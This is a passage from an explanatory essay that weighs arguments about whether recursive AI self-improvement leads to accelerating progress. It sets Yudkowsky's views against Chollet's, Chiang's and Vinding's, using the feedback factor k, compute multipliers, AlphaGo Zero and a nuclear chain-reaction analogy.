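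He goes on to estimate how many AIs it would take to replace all those people. Since only one person in several thousand can get a physics PhD, he suggests that developers might have to create several thousand AIs of ordinary human ability to get one good physicist. Matching the innovation of the whole human race might therefore take billions. But this overlooks the main advantage of software, which is that it can be copied. Developers would need to find only one good physicist. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet points out that every new person, by contrast, has to start learning from scratch. Developers would probably still need many different AIs for variety, but nothing like eight billion.

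### Why acceleration does not follow

Suppose, however, that steps 1 to 4 are true. An AI company then has no human staff. Its AI chooses the goals, designs each successor and runs as many copies as the chips allow, and every successor is a better researcher than the last. As Forethought's figures showed, progress at such a company could still slow down if k is below 1 or speed up if k is above 1. Step 5 therefore also depends on the value of k, which steps 1 to 4 don't establish.

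Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could in principle lead to growth that keeps speeding up. They add that in real systems, obstacles usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, so a graph of progress looks like an S. Nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research. The curve could flatten soon after AI matched human researchers, or only after AI had far surpassed them.

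Exponential growth, which k = 1 produces, can be slow. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest a year. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion" because the money takes about 70 years to double. At 1% a day, it would double in about 70 days. So for progress to accelerate as never before, k has to be above 1 and each round of improvement has to be short.

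AI companies sometimes make the same leap as step 5. Willison (2026) quotes a statement, apparently by Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing needed to train a model. A multiplier of four cuts the computing for a model from 100 units to 25, and a second cuts it to 6.25. According to the statement, Claude will eventually find these multipliers by itself, and their number will therefore grow "faster and faster". But finding one every year produces steady exponential progress, even if an AI finds them all. They would arrive faster and faster only if each one helped Claude find the next enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding them as the easy ones run out.

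Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This is plausible for an AI working alone, since k is unlikely to be exactly 1. But as long as people keep adding improvements, a k below 1 can speed up progress without causing an explosion. This may be happening at Anthropic.

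### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

Chollet and Chiang both accept that recursive self-improvement happens, but they think civilisation does it, not a single mind.

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture, so improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He says most of people's ability to solve problems lies in books, computers and other shared tools, which people have long used to make better ones. His other examples of such loops include robots that make better robots and empires that use conquered land to conquer more. In each case, he argues, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck. He claims that science has therefore progressed at a roughly constant rate, with about as much progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900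 and 1950.

Chiang argues that inventing calculus didn't make Isaac Newton more intelligent, but it let him solve new problems, and it helped later mathematicians even more because they could build further methods on it. Vinding takes the idea furthest, arguing that if progress depends on the whole economy, then asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again.

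Yudkowsky replied to several of Chollet's points by asking why they didn't apply to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body and surroundings and is a small part of a larger system, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also rejected the claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress, because the world economy has grown exponentially.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations by playing one another and studying old games. AlphaGo Zero started with none of this knowledge and surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky challenged anyone who thinks a single AI can't outdo civilisation at designing AI to explain how that differs from playing Go.

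AlphaGo Zero could learn from an enormous number of games, each with a definite result, because the rules of Go determine who has won and a computer can play a game at almost no cost. An AI research project may need weeks of expensive computing, and researchers may still disagree about whether it succeeded. Salvaggio and Narayanan describe this as a distinction between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. Some AI research, such as making code run faster, is quite like Go, while other parts, such as choosing a research question, are much less like it. AI agents have made their fastest progress on the research that is like Go.

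Whether civilisation or a single AI does the improving may also matter less than it seems. AI systems already work inside companies that employ thousands of people and draw on research from around the world. Chollet expected civilisation to use AI to keep making better AI. If AI takes over more and more of that work, civilisation could still be improving itself, only much faster than before.

Chollet thought better brains would not qualitatively change the self-improvement loop, which had already been running for a long time. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless". A nuclear weapon also works through a feedback loop, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The outcome depends on how many further splits each split causes on average. At 0.99 the reaction dies away, while at 1.01 it is about 20,000 times as large after a thousand rounds. The material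 and the process can be almost the same in both cases, so a small difference in degree produces what looks like a difference in kind.

Vinding and Chollet could therefore be right that AI continues a very old process and still be wrong about how it will turn out. But novelty alone doesn't put k above 1. Yudkowsky described EURISKO as "a cycle more closed than anything that had ever existed in this universe", yet its self-improvement stalled.
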